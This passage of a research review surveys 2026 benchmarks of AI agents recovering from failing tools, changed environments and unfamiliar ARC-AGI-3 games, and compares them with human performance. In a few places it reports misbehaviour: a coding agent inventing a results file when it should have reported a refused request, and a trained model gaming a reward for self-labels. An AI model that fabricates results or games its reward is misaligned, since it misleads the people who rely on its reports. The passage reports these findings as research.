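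The comparison also leaves out factors other than size that might improve recovery. The warning alone raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average recovery rate from 36.7% to 47.3%, about twice the fitted gain for a tenfold larger model. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* found that training on examples of recovery can help too. The factor of 3.66 describes six models at one point in time and doesn't predict how quickly future agents will improve.

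### Is diagnosis the bottleneck?

An agent that fails after a fault might not understand what went wrong, or it might understand but lack the time or skill to fix it. Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Function Calling*, tried to separate these possibilities. They built 1,106 tasks with five kinds of trouble:

- documentation that no longer matches the tool
- requests that lose or change information on the way to the tool
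- timeouts and crashes
- answers in an unexpected format
- sources that conflict

Every task remained solvable. The best of 12 models, ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, solved 51.3% of them, compared with 45.3% for GPT-5.4 and 41% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The researchers then tested five models on 200 of the tasks. When a model failed, they either told it what was wrong with the tools or gave it ten more rounds of interaction with no explanation. They also ran the same tasks with working tools, which raised success by roughly 35 to 50 percentage points over the original attempts. The explanation raised success by 25.5 to 35.5 points, recovering most of the loss, while the extra rounds added only 3.5 to 11.5. GPT-5.4 Mini reached 84% with the explanation and 52% with the extra rounds, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 77.5% and 53.5%.

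This is good evidence that a lack of computation wasn't the main problem. Agents rarely gave up immediately. After the first failed call, they most often tried the same tool again, and models that retried more weren't consistently more accurate. In nearly half of the failed runs, the agent kept using tools without making progress.

It is less clear from the experiment whether diagnosis was the skill the agents lacked. They received both forms of help only after the benchmark had compared their answer with the correct one and found it wrong. In ordinary use, nobody has the answer in advance, so the agent would first have to suspect a problem. A hint about the cause can also suggest the repair. For example, an agent told that a tool has renamed a field needs little further planning. The results show that these agents could often finish the task once somebody else had noticed the failure and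 explained the fault.

In *ParaRecover*, Guan, Yin and Shen (2026) found a different weakness, in how models revise a plan after an error. They gave models partly completed plans containing any of 14 types of error, such as a missing dependency or a redundant tool call, and separately scored how well the models explained what had gone wrong and how well they revised the plan. On the easier tasks, GPT-5.2 scored 82 out of 100 for its diagnoses but only 41 for its revisions, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 79 and 55. Both went on to complete more than 90% of the tasks.

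The two findings are compatible. Guan and colleagues asked the models at every round to reflect on the previous plan and its results, so the models were already looking for problems. The score for revising a plan also penalised unnecessary changes and extra rounds, so a model that repaired a plan inefficiently could finish the task and still score badly. Redundant calls were the hardest errors to diagnose for the small model and the large model that the researchers examined closely. Such calls produce no error message, and a task can succeed despite them.

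### The same message in a different place

An agent can ignore even an explicit error message, depending on where the message appears. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, November 2026) tested this with 13 open models of 3 billion to 70 billion parameters. An agent normally receives an error as the output of the tool that failed. The researchers varied whether the message stayed there or appeared in a note addressed to the model, and whether the failed call remained in the conversation. In some versions they added a sentence of guidance, such as advice to retry.

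In the first study, under the usual arrangement, five of the six main models correctly repeated the call after a temporary error in 37% of cases or fewer. When the error appeared in a note instead, the same five acted correctly almost every time, even without added guidance. But deleting the failed call from the conversation made some Llama models much less likely to stop after errors they could not fix. In a later study, under the usual arrangement, Llama-3.3-70B correctly stopped after 95% of such errors. It stopped after only 2% when a note replaced the failed call, and after 100% when the failed call was kept and the note was added as a new turn.

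The researchers built that last version into the software that runs the model and tested it on ToolMaze's explicit faults. Success rose by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for larger ones. The software recognised many errors poorly, so it gave the right guidance in only 29.8% of cases. An alternative that was given the exact type of every injected fault scored another 17 to 19 points higher. On Loud/Quiet, a set of 24 longer tasks, the change made no measurable difference.

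In a small test outside a benchmark, a coding agent had to fetch data from a service that refused access, then write a file of results. With the usual error messages, Qwen3-32B reported the refusal in three of six runs and invented a results file in the other three. With the new arrangement, it reported the refusal in all six and wrote no file. The smaller Qwen3-8B went from four honest reports in six runs to six.

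These experiments measure how models respond to information more than how well they diagnose faults themselves, especially where the guidance states what to do. They also cover only open models with 70 billion parameters or fewer. But a low recovery score in another test may partly reflect how the harness presents errors. If so, developers could fix some of the weakness without training a new model or calling in a person.

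### When the change has already gone through

Advice to retry is dangerous if the first attempt worked. Suppose the factory's agent pays the second carrier, but the connection drops before the receipt arrives and the agent sees a timeout. If it pays again, the factory may pay twice, but if it doesn't, the carrier may go unpaid. In *UndoBench*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) studied faults of this kind in simulated business software, including payments and databases.

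The researchers ran each task twice, once with the fault and once without. They measured recovery only where the agent had completed the task without the fault, so that tasks it couldn't do anyway didn't count as failed recoveries. In the main study, two small Llama models completed 83.5% of tasks without a fault. When the confirmation was lost after a change had gone through, they recovered in 46.7% of the qualifying pairs.

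Newer and more capable models didn't avoid the problem. Under a common policy of repeating a failed call up to three times, Gemini 3.8 Flash recovered in 21.1% of qualifying pairs and duplicated a change in 65.6% of all its trials. For GLM-5.2, the figures were 21.9% and 51.3%. The retry policy accounts for much of this, so the figures don't measure the models' judgement alone. The averages are also uncertain because there were only 12 kinds of task.

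Recovery depended heavily on when the fault occurred. Under the same retry policy, the two newer models together recovered in 78.4% of qualifying pairs when the fault came before any change, compared with 21.5% when it came just after. Faults halfway through a change were the hardest to recover from, and retrying alone never worked on the four tasks that allowed them. Checking the state of the system before each retry raised recovery to 25.9%, but all of those successes came from one task, in which the agent could see that a new cloud service already existed and continue from there. In another task, a leftover lock file blocked any further change, and the agent lacked the authority to remove it.

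Changing the tools was the most effective remedy for lost confirmations. A server can attach a unique key to each request and ignore a second request with the same key, which makes retrying safe. Only three of the 12 tasks originally used services that did this. When Sah and colleagues extended it to all 12, recovery by the two newer models rose from 33.2% to 97.2%, and duplicates disappeared. This required neither better models nor a human supervisor. It is a clear case of the moving frontier that Gray and Suri describe.

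### Whether a route is left

Random faults can be a misleading test of an agent's skill. An agent that always retries looks robust if the fault clears, and one that sensibly switches to another tool may do badly if the second tool fails too. In *BENCH2ROBUST*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) therefore decide in advance what each task will require. Either the original route stays open and a retry can work, or one route is blocked and the agent must switch, or every route is blocked and it should stop and escalate.

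They tested seven models on ten sets of tasks, mostly in customer service. The models did worse with faults in 69 of the 70 combinations of model and task set, by as much as 46.7 percentage points. The only exception was a small improvement on a set of 50 tasks, which could easily be chance. MiniMax-M2.5, one of the strongest models, fell from 91.2% to 71.1% on telecom support tasks.

By default, each call to an unblocked tool had a 40% chance of a fault, within certain limits. In a separate check on retail tasks, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model succeeded about 64% of the time without faults, 53.2% when the chance of a fault was 5%, and 21.6% when it was 40%. The larger losses therefore reflect a service with severe problems rather than normal operation.

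Chen and colleagues then gave the same model a written guide listing alternative tools, rules for when to retry or escalate, and estimates of how often it recovered from each kind of error. Without any retraining, success under faults rose from 20.1% to 36.9%. Adding reinforcement learning raised it to 40.8%, with almost no change on tasks without faults. After each test task, the system updated its estimates using the benchmark's grade, which a deployed agent might not receive as quickly.

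Unlike in ToolMaze, explicit faults hurt this model more than silent ones. It succeeded on 6.2% of tasks with server errors and 12.4% of those with timeouts, but 33.8% of those with false information. This is probably because an explicit fault in *BENCH2ROBUST* prevents the tool from acting, while a silent one lets the action go through and changes only what the agent reads. The false detail may sometimes not matter, whereas ToolMaze corrupted values that later steps needed. The harm from a silent failure depends on what the agent does with the wrong result.

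The tests also treat impossible tasks differently. *BENCH2ROBUST* includes them in training but doesn't score them, because the underlying benchmarks give no credit for stopping. Its results therefore don't show whether the agents know when to hand a case to a person. ToolMaze gives credit for stopping. Its scores on these tasks were very low with the standard prompt, but a warning raised them sharply for some models.

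### What a person would have done

All of these experiments use simulated faults, usually with a known remedy. *UndoBench* injects one fault per run, while a real outage can affect several systems at once and leave misleading traces in each. Real faults also don't follow a published list of error types. But a company can give its agents information that the tests withhold, such as a record of recent outages.

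The strongest models ToolMaze tested were GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Developers have since released more capable ones, so the scores don't show how well the best current agents handle failing tools. Low scores can go out of date quickly, as they did on ARC-AGI-3, a test built from unfamiliar games.

The larger gap for the question of human advantage is that ToolMaze has no human baseline, and the other studies appear to have none either. People mainly checked the tests. Tian and colleagues had five reviewers spend 800 hours checking that the tasks were sound, and Guan and colleagues asked people to check an AI judge's scores. Neither check measured how well a person would do the tasks.

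People might not do well on these tests either, even though the faults look obvious. A booking with no booking number stands out to somebody who has been asked to find an error, but a clerk working through a dozen responses, told to complete every step and given no reason to distrust the software, might miss it. A fair comparison would test both people and agents with and without a warning to look for errors.

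## Experiments that change the environment under a working plan

A plan can fail even when every tool works as designed. Suppose the factory's agent has saved shipping labels in the same folder for a year, and then somebody makes the folder read-only. The goal is the same, but the plan relied on the unstated assumption that the agent could save files there, which is no longer true. Such a change is an environmental novelty, which breaks an assumption behind a working strategy but leaves the task solvable.

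Research on "open-world novelty" extended machine learning's long-running study of distribution shift to agents that have to act. In *NovPhy* (2023), for example, researchers inverted gravity in a version of Angry Birds, told some agents but not others when the change came, and also tested human players.

### Breaking one assumption at a time

Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, built a pipeline called AGNI that creates such changes automatically. Their agents work in a terminal, a text window for typing commands to a computer. Each task consists of an instruction, a software environment and an automatic grader, and AGNI alters only the environment. It works in five steps:

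1. GPT-5.5 attempts the original task eight times. AGNI drops the task if every attempt fails.
2. GPT-5.5 then examines the runs and lists the assumptions behind them, such as that a folder accepts new files or that a command behaves in the usual way.
3. It proposes changes that would each break one assumption, and builds the most promising ones along with a new solution for each.
4. AGNI runs the old and new solutions in the altered environment. It keeps the task only if the old one fails and the new one works.
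5. GPT-5.5 attempts the altered task eight times without being told of the change. At least one attempt must succeed, every successful run must show that the agent adapted, and no run may show cheating.

One of the original tasks was to count log lines containing words such as "ERROR". AGNI stored the same logs in a different text encoding, so an ordinary search returned zero. This is a silent failure, because zero is a valid count. In one run, GPT-5.4-mini inspected the files after getting this result and decoded them. In another, the more capable GPT-5.5 repeated its search and reported zeros.

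Singh and colleagues compare an agent's success rate on the original task, on the altered task, and on the altered task when the instruction discloses the change. They define three measures:

adaptation gap = original rate − altered rate

disclosure gain = disclosed rate − altered rate

recovery fraction = disclosure gain / adaptation gap

If an agent solves 80% of the original tasks, 50% of the altered ones, and 71% of the altered ones when the change is disclosed, its adaptation gap is 30 points (80 − 50), its disclosure gain is 21 points (71 − 50), and its recovery fraction is 70% (21 / 30).

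### How much the agents lost

The researchers tested seven models on 345 pairs of tasks from three collections, with five attempts per task. The table shows the success rate on the original tasks before each arrow and the rate on the altered tasks after it.

| Model | Endless Terminals (140 pairs) | TB-Lite (118 pairs) | Terminal-Bench 2 (87 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% → 74.5% | 93.2% → 71.7% | 88.8% → 79.7% |
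| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% → 74.7% | 83.6% → 58.3% | 73.8% → 61.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% → 74.2% | 70.2% → 49.3% | 66.0% → 54.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% → 61.9% | 65.0% → 39.5% | 75.9% → 46.6% |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% → 35.5% | 48.3% → 16.6% | 40.0% → 16.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% → 29.4% | 52.7% → 17.6% | 28.0% → 13.3% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% → 23.6% | 32.4% → 10.3% | 21.1% → 6.9% |
| Average gap | 30.7 points | 26.0 points | 16.5 points |

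Every model did worse on the altered tasks in every collection. How well a model did on the original tasks only partly predicted how much its score would drop. On Endless Terminals, GPT-5.4-mini scored higher than Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the original tasks but more than 12 points lower than both on the altered ones.

The gap in points can understate a model's losses when it had few successes to begin with. On Terminal-Bench 2, Mistral-Large-3's gap was about half of GPT-5.4-mini's, but it lost two-thirds of its successes, compared with 39% for GPT-5.4-mini.

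These averages don't estimate how often a change in a real office would make an agent fail. Singh and colleagues deliberately mixed tasks and changes of different difficulty, and a different mix would have given different averages. AGNI also makes only one change per task. GPT-5.5 rated 72% of the changes at least 4 out of 5 for plausibility in practice, but no outside record of real changes supports that rating.

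A bigger limitation is that Singh and colleagues kept an altered task only if GPT-5.5 solved it at least once in eight attempts. This probably makes GPT-5.5 look better in the comparison. It also excludes the exceptions that matter most to the claim of a lasting human advantage, which are those that a leading agent can't resolve but a person might. Singh and colleagues report no human baseline, so we don't know whether an experienced engineer would have lost 5 points on these tasks or 40.

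Because the assumptions came from GPT-5.5's own runs, the changes might have missed other models' strategies. This seems to have been a smaller problem, since in each collection every model used the altered component in more than 90% of its runs.

### Noticing the change and finding its cause

Singh and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label each turn of the altered Endless Terminals runs to see where agents went wrong. An agent "recognised" a change if it treated the evidence as unexpected, "diagnosed" it if it identified the cause well enough to respond, and "revised" its strategy if a new method got past the obstacle.

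GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20, a model from xAI, recognised the change about equally often, in 80.6% and 80.0% of runs. But GPT-5.5 diagnosed it in 78.5% of runs and revised its strategy in 77.5%, compared with 55.3% and 47.1% for Grok. Grok repeated a failed approach at least once in 40.7% of runs, while GPT-5.5 did so in 9.8%.

The 47.1% figure includes only revisions that worked, so Grok may have tried to change course more often than that. The drop in diagnosis is therefore better evidence of a difference in skill. But GPT-5.5 labelled its own runs as well as its competitors'. The labelling prompt also included the final grade, with an instruction not to infer the earlier stages from it.

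The two models also ran with different reasoning settings, with GPT-5.5 at high effort and Grok without extended reasoning. Effort can matter a great deal. GPT-5.4-mini solved 41.5% of the altered tasks at low effort and 61.9% at high effort. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 74.2% with its reasoning turned off, almost as many as GPT-5.5, so extra reasoning isn't always necessary.

The two models differed in diagnosis, but most of GPT-5.5's own failures seem to have begun earlier, when it didn't notice the change. It failed about a quarter of the altered tasks and never recognised the change in about a fifth of its runs. When it did diagnose the change, it succeeded 96% of the time. A human checker would therefore have to notice changes more reliably than GPT-5.5 to be of much use.

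Telling agents about the change, without giving them a workaround, recovered 71.7% of the adaptation gap on average, with a range of 59.2% to 82.1% across models. This agrees with what Tian and colleagues found when they explained tool faults to agents, though here the agents learned of the problem before they started and could plan around it. A company could avoid much of the loss without handing the work to a person if it told its agents about changes it had made, such as new folder permissions, but it can't warn them about changes that nobody there knows about.

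### Training on altered tasks

Singh and colleagues next tested whether training could improve adaptation. They trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on 8,000 ordinary tasks using reinforcement learning, and another on 4,000 ordinary tasks and altered versions of the same 4,000. A third copy trained on the ordinary tasks with a method called ECHO, which also teaches the model to predict what the terminal will print. All the test tasks were new to the models.

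| Training of Qwen3-8B | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Share of successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 36.3% | 7.1% | 80% |
| Ordinary tasks | 56.9% | 11.1% | 80% |
| Ordinary tasks with ECHO | 68.7% | 26.3% | 62% |
| Ordinary and altered tasks | 59.8% | 29.5% | 51% |
| Ordinary and altered tasks, labelling each action | 64.3% | 37.9% | 41% |

Standard training on ordinary tasks improved routine work much more than it improved adaptation. The adaptation gap widened from 29.2 to 45.8 points, although the share of successes lost hardly changed. A developer who trained agents only on routine tasks in this way would see something like the pattern many people expect to last, in which agents get steadily better at routine work but still fail when something changes.

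Training on altered tasks as well weakened that pattern without hurting performance on the original ones. The larger Qwen3-14B also improved, solving 35.5% of altered tasks after training on the pairs, compared with 24.6% after ordinary training. The last row of the table shows a further gain when the model also had to label each command with its purpose, such as inspecting, diagnosing or revising.

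Rewarding the labels themselves was less successful. Under one scheme, the model earned extra reward for trying new fixes after labelling a step as diagnosis or revision. It then used one of those labels after 88.2% of failures, up from 31.5%, but its success rate on altered tasks fell to 25.1%.

AGNI can produce training examples without people writing them, and a weakness that developers can reproduce by the thousand is unlikely to protect anyone's job for long, as Amodei argues. But AGNI created both the training and the test changes, so some of the improvement may come from familiarity with the kinds of change it tends to make. On TB-Lite, a separate collection, Qwen3-8B's success on altered tasks rose only from 2.7% to 5.0%, though it could do few of those tasks in the first place. The best-trained version still lost two-fifths of its successes when the environment changed.

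### Disruptions in the middle of a task

AGNI's changes are in place before the agent begins. *STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces the disruption partway through, when the agent may already have acted on the old facts. For example, a hotel booking times out while the agent is still planning the trip, or a reserved vehicle moves to a different depot. The test has 227 tasks, with nine kinds of disruption in time, space or both. In 30 of the tasks, the disruption makes the goal impossible, and the agent should recognise this and tell the user.

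Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the models from major developers, succeeded on 35.4% of tasks. It solved 41.8% of the easy tasks, which need at most one corrective action, and 23.7% of the hard ones, in which one problem can set off others. Even with eight attempts at each task, no model tested this way solved half of them.

Hui and colleagues found three recurring mistakes in the failed runs. Some agents kept acting on old information, for example by retrying a route after it had closed. Others misread the cause and treated a legal restriction as a technical fault. A third group stopped at a partial fix without checking it, as when an agent reallocated supplies but left some demand unmet. In the cancelled delivery example, such an agent would book a second carrier without checking whether it could arrive by Friday.

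The disruptions clearly account for some of the low score, since four models did better when the researchers removed them, but it is hard to tell how much. Some of the tasks may also be impossible to complete. A language model generated them, and the checks that Hui and colleagues describe focus on whether each disruption defeats the original plan. Three people reviewed the tasks for consistency, apparently without attempting them. AGNI's rule that a new solution must work is a stronger safeguard against impossible tasks.

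Agents were better at recognising impossible tasks than at solving the others. Claude Sonnet 4.6 handled 58.9% of the impossible tasks correctly. The tests differ in many ways, but this is another sign that the model's very low score for stopping in ToolMaze was due in large part to that test's instructions.

Training also helped here. Hui and colleagues edited successful runs to remove blind retries and add missing checks, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the edited runs, and then used reinforcement learning. The model's overall score rose from 10.6% to 27.2%. They write in the abstract that it outperforms leading models, but in the full results it scored below all five closed models tested and several open ones.

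The impossible tasks make up 13% of the test but account for about 43% of the improvement. The small model's score on them rose from 10% to 64.4%, the highest of any model. Its scores on the easy, medium and hard tasks also rose by 10 or 11 points each, so it wasn't simply giving up more readily.

### Rules that change without notice

A closed route or an expired booking usually leaves some trace in a tool's output. In *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026), the only sign of a change is that decisions that used to work start producing worse results. The agent handles 96 cases in a field such as finance or healthcare, in 12 batches of eight. For each case, it sees eight pieces of information and chooses one of four actions. A hidden rule determines the best action, and the agent can investigate the rule by submitting its own test cases. After the fifth, sixth or seventh batch,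 the rule changes so that one relevant factor is replaced by another and the effect of a different factor is reversed.

On a scale where random choices score 0 and perfect choices score 100, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 67.3 and GPT-6 Sol scored 61.9. These models are newer than those in the AGNI experiments. The six models that had learned something useful about the rule lost an average of 26.9 points in the first batch after the change. In the last two batches they were still 6.9 to 19.2 points below their earlier level, though they had only five to seven batches to recover.

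Agents often failed to update their description of the rule, giving exactly the same one before and after the change in 36.3% of the episodes where Wang and colleagues could compare them. Agents were better at noticing that a new factor mattered than that a familiar factor's effect had reversed. In real work, a purchasing agent that has learned to prefer a supplier's express service might keep paying for it after the supplier moves its express parcels to a slower route.

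Still, the models had trouble learning the rule in the first place, and the change wasn't the main reason for their low scores. When the rule stayed the same throughout, scores rose by only 6.2 points on average, and GPT-6 Sol's barely moved. The average score fell by 2 points when the models had to run more tests, so choosing informative tests may have been the harder part.

The design also withheld information that a working agent would normally have. By default, the software deleted each completed case and the agent's choice from its context, leaving only the resulting scores and the agent's own tests. Keeping those records raised the average by 9.4 points, more than removing the rule change did. A firm can keep them with an ordinary log. People rated whether a sample of the scenarios was realistic but did not play them, so it is unclear how quickly a person would notice the rule change.

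### A game with several kinds of trouble at once

Real exceptions can also overlap with poor information and unreliable equipment. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, February 2026) combines these problems in a small grid game. The agent must collect three keys and leave through a door, but it sees only the squares around it, and some of those are shown incorrectly. Moves sometimes fail, and hazards spread. Conditions shift every 25 steps, the agent jumps to another square every 50, and after 100 steps its actions become less reliable or more costly.

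With all of this switched on, no model won more than half its games. On the smallest grid, Gemini 3 Pro won 50%, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash each won 48%, and GPT-5 mini won 34%. On the largest grid, the same four won between 26% and 38%. Qwen3, running without extended reasoning, won one game out of 150. It used much of its energy early on interacting with squares whose effects it didn't know.

Each result comes from 50 games, so the true win rate could easily be 14 points higher or lower than measured. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka also varied one kind of trouble at a time and reported some surprising benefits. For example, GPT-5.2 won nearly every game when it jumped to another square every 10 steps. But they ran only five games at each setting, too few to separate such an effect from luck.

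The game also tests adaptation less than its list of changes suggests. The four stronger models' winning games averaged between 23 and 85 steps, depending on the model, so many ended before the agent's own abilities changed at step 100. The main results don't include a version with the disturbances turned off, so they don't show how many games the models would have lost without them.

Some games may have been impossible to win. The standard map contains only two of the three keys, and the third has to come from a hidden square or from one of two special squares, each of which produces a key at most half the time. If some games were unwinnable, a 50% win rate is closer to the maximum than it looks. Testing a few human players could have shown how close it is.

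## Unfamiliar games played by both people and AI

Researchers need tasks that are new to both people and agents to find out which cope better with novelty. A purchasing clerk who beats an agent at sorting out a cancelled delivery may have dealt with forty before, and an agent that beats the clerk may have trained on thousands. Invented games avoid much of this problem because neither people nor agents have had a chance to practise them.

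The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of 135 such games, only 25 of them public. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts. Players aren't told what the keys do or what counts as winning, and have to find out by trying things. Each game's first level is easy, and later levels add new rules or combine old ones. The designers avoided letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so players need only basic ideas about objects, space and movement.

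The games test diagnosis and replanning, especially when a theory that worked on one level fails on the next. They leave out two other steps of exception handling. Players don't have to notice that a routine has failed, because they know from the start that they have something to work out, and they never need permission to act.

An agent's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. For each level it completes,

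level score = min(1.15, h/a)²,

where h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a is the number the agent took. An agent that matches the baseline scores 100% on that level, and one that takes twice as many actions scores 25%. Later levels count for more, and the final score is an average over all the games. A score of 25% therefore doesn't mean that an agent solved a quarter of the games, since it might have finished all of them with twice as many actions as people needed. Only moves in the game count, so an agent can think for as long as it likes before each one.

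### What "humans score 100%" means

The foundation tested members of the public at a centre in San Francisco, without selecting them for any skill. Its paper reports 486 participants and 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, while ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458 participants. Each person could attempt each game only once, was prompted to finish after 20 minutes, and received a fixed fee plus $5 for every game solved.

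About ten people tried each game, and the foundation accepted a game only if at least two of them completed every level. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that every game met this condition. The figure reflects how the games were chosen as much as what people can do, because the designers revised or dropped any game that proved too hard.

Individuals did much less well. The foundation's figures for the public games total 145 complete solutions in 342 attempts, a success rate of 42%. All ten people who played one game solved it, but only two of the 14 who played another did. At least eight of the other 12 completed six or more of its nine levels. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the same records that the average human tester scored 48%. OpenAI has a reason to prefer a low human figure, but its estimate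 is consistent with the 42% success rate.

People could probably have done better with more patience. Half of the unsuccessful attempts lasted less than six minutes, and the $5 bonus gave players a reason to abandon a hard game for an easier one. But the private games, which the foundation uses to score AI models, are harder for people than the public ones.

The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, so it leaves out everybody who got stuck. An agent that matches the baseline is playing as well as a typical successful player, rather than a typical tester.

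### From under 1% to 100%

When the foundation launched the test in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% that spring, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. By the end of July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%, as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reported.

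In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9% with a "provider adapter", which also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves. In November, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was the first model to reach 100%. According to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), ARC Prize's report of 4 December gives the same result and adds scores for rival models.

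| Reported in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

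GPT-6 Astra, with the adapter and at its highest reasoning setting, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and on average used 51.7% fewer per level. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could finish the games, because it thought an AI would need to explore far more. Programs that try moves blindly still do. But ARC Prize now says that once a leading model understands a game's rules, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do.

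### The dispute over harnesses

Astra's two scores differ because of what each harness lets the model remember. In July, OpenAI complained that the official harness threw away GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages.

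OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises old material that the official harness would delete. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output.

ARC Prize kept its harness simple because a common interface makes models easier to compare, and a specially built harness can contain its designers' knowledge of the games. In the foundation's early tests, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. The foundation also released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

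François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepted part of OpenAI's complaint. In his reply, which The Decoder reported, he ruled out harnesses made for the test but allowed general settings available to every customer. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score.

OpenAI reported a score of 99.9% in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, and said that the model "saturates" the test. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, objected that many reports had compared this score with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. She also pointed out that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning effort set to "none", well above its best score in the standard harness.

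Her headline goes too far, though. With much the same settings, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3%, on easier games, so most of the gap between that and 99.9% must come from the model. When both models used the standard harness, the score still rose from 7.8% in July to 62.7% in September.

The adapter is the fairer of the two for a comparison with people, because a human player remembers why they made their last move, and an agent at work would normally keep its reasoning too. But the choice matters less than the dispute suggests. Even Astra's 62.7% on the harder private games is above the 48% that OpenAI estimated for the average tester on the public ones. The two scores come from different conditions, and people had less time, but they are not evidence that a typical person was still ahead.

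### What a solved game costs

Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 private games in that part of the test. ARC Prize puts the cost of a human attempt at $12.78, plus $5 if the person succeeds. Ten attempts at one game would therefore cost from about $138 if two people solved it, the minimum under the foundation's rule, to about $178 if all ten did. In September 2026, paying ten people to try an unfamiliar game was still cheaper than paying for one attempt by Astra, although a single person was much less likely to succeed than Astra.

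This matters for the economic reading of the claim, under which people can keep handling exceptions even if agents do it better. But prices are a weak basis for a lasting advantage. Astra's higher-scoring run cost less than its best run with the standard harness, which cost $26,098. An agent also doesn't need a leading company's servers to do fairly well. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built on a freely available model that ran on one graphics card for nine hours without internet access. It scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard of ARC Prize's 2026 competition. The system tested guesses with short bursts of actions, then saved confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files for later use.

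### How the models learned the rules, or failed to

The earlier models often observed individual effects in a game correctly but misinterpreted how the game as a whole worked. ARC Prize examined 160 records of play by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and found that this was the most common failure. In one game, Opus had identified by its fourth action that one key rotated a container, and by its sixth that another poured paint. But it never inferred that it should rotate the container before pouring, to reproduce a pattern shown in the corner.

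Success could also hide a misunderstanding. Opus finished the first level of another game in 37 actions while working from the mistaken theory that a click teleported its character. When the second level required players to match shapes and push them, Opus adapted that theory instead of dropping it, and never recovered. An agent at work could make the same mistake by treating a fix that happened to work as proof of what had gone wrong.

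GPT-5.5 had more ideas but didn't commit to them. In a game about reflections, it identified the mirror effect but kept comparing the game to Tetris, Frogger and Pong. ARC Prize attributed this to difficulty turning observations into a compact theory. The harness may also have contributed, because a player that forgets its reasoning after each move will keep reopening old questions. OpenAI later traced much of GPT-5.6 Sol's confusion to the loss of its earlier reasoning.

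GPT-6 Astra was much better at building a model of a game. It invented a compact notation for each game to record where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make next. One plan read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where the first number in each step refers to a coloured mechanism. Astra could use the rules it had recorded to work out the result of a move before making it.

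ARC Prize also tried Astra in a harness that let it write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, a second for combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. A fourth program compared Astra's predictions with what it observed. An agent can notice silent failures this way, because a wrong result won't match the prediction. The human testers had no such tools, so this version is a weaker comparison between Astra and people.

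### Recovering from a wrong idea

Scores don't show whether people and models recover from mistakes in the same way. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) asked people to think aloud while they played the 25 public games. They collected 144 successful runs by 64 people and compared them with the published records of AI agents.

Successful human players corrected 11 of the 15 wrong beliefs about the rules that the researchers identified in their speech (73%), and successful agents corrected 451 of 593 (76%). Fifteen cases are too few to rule out a sizeable difference in either direction. People also don't voice every belief, and the agents had harnesses designed for these games. The comparison offers no evidence that people are better at correcting wrong beliefs, but it can't show that the two are equal.

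The two groups did differ in how they described the rules. Half of the human runs included a description that left out details, such as saying only that an enemy "follows" the player, compared with 14.3% of the agents' runs. The agents' notes sometimes gave the exact number of cells an object moved. People were also more likely to explore without a particular guess in mind. A rough theory may be quicker to form and easier to revise, but the study doesn't test whether it helps.

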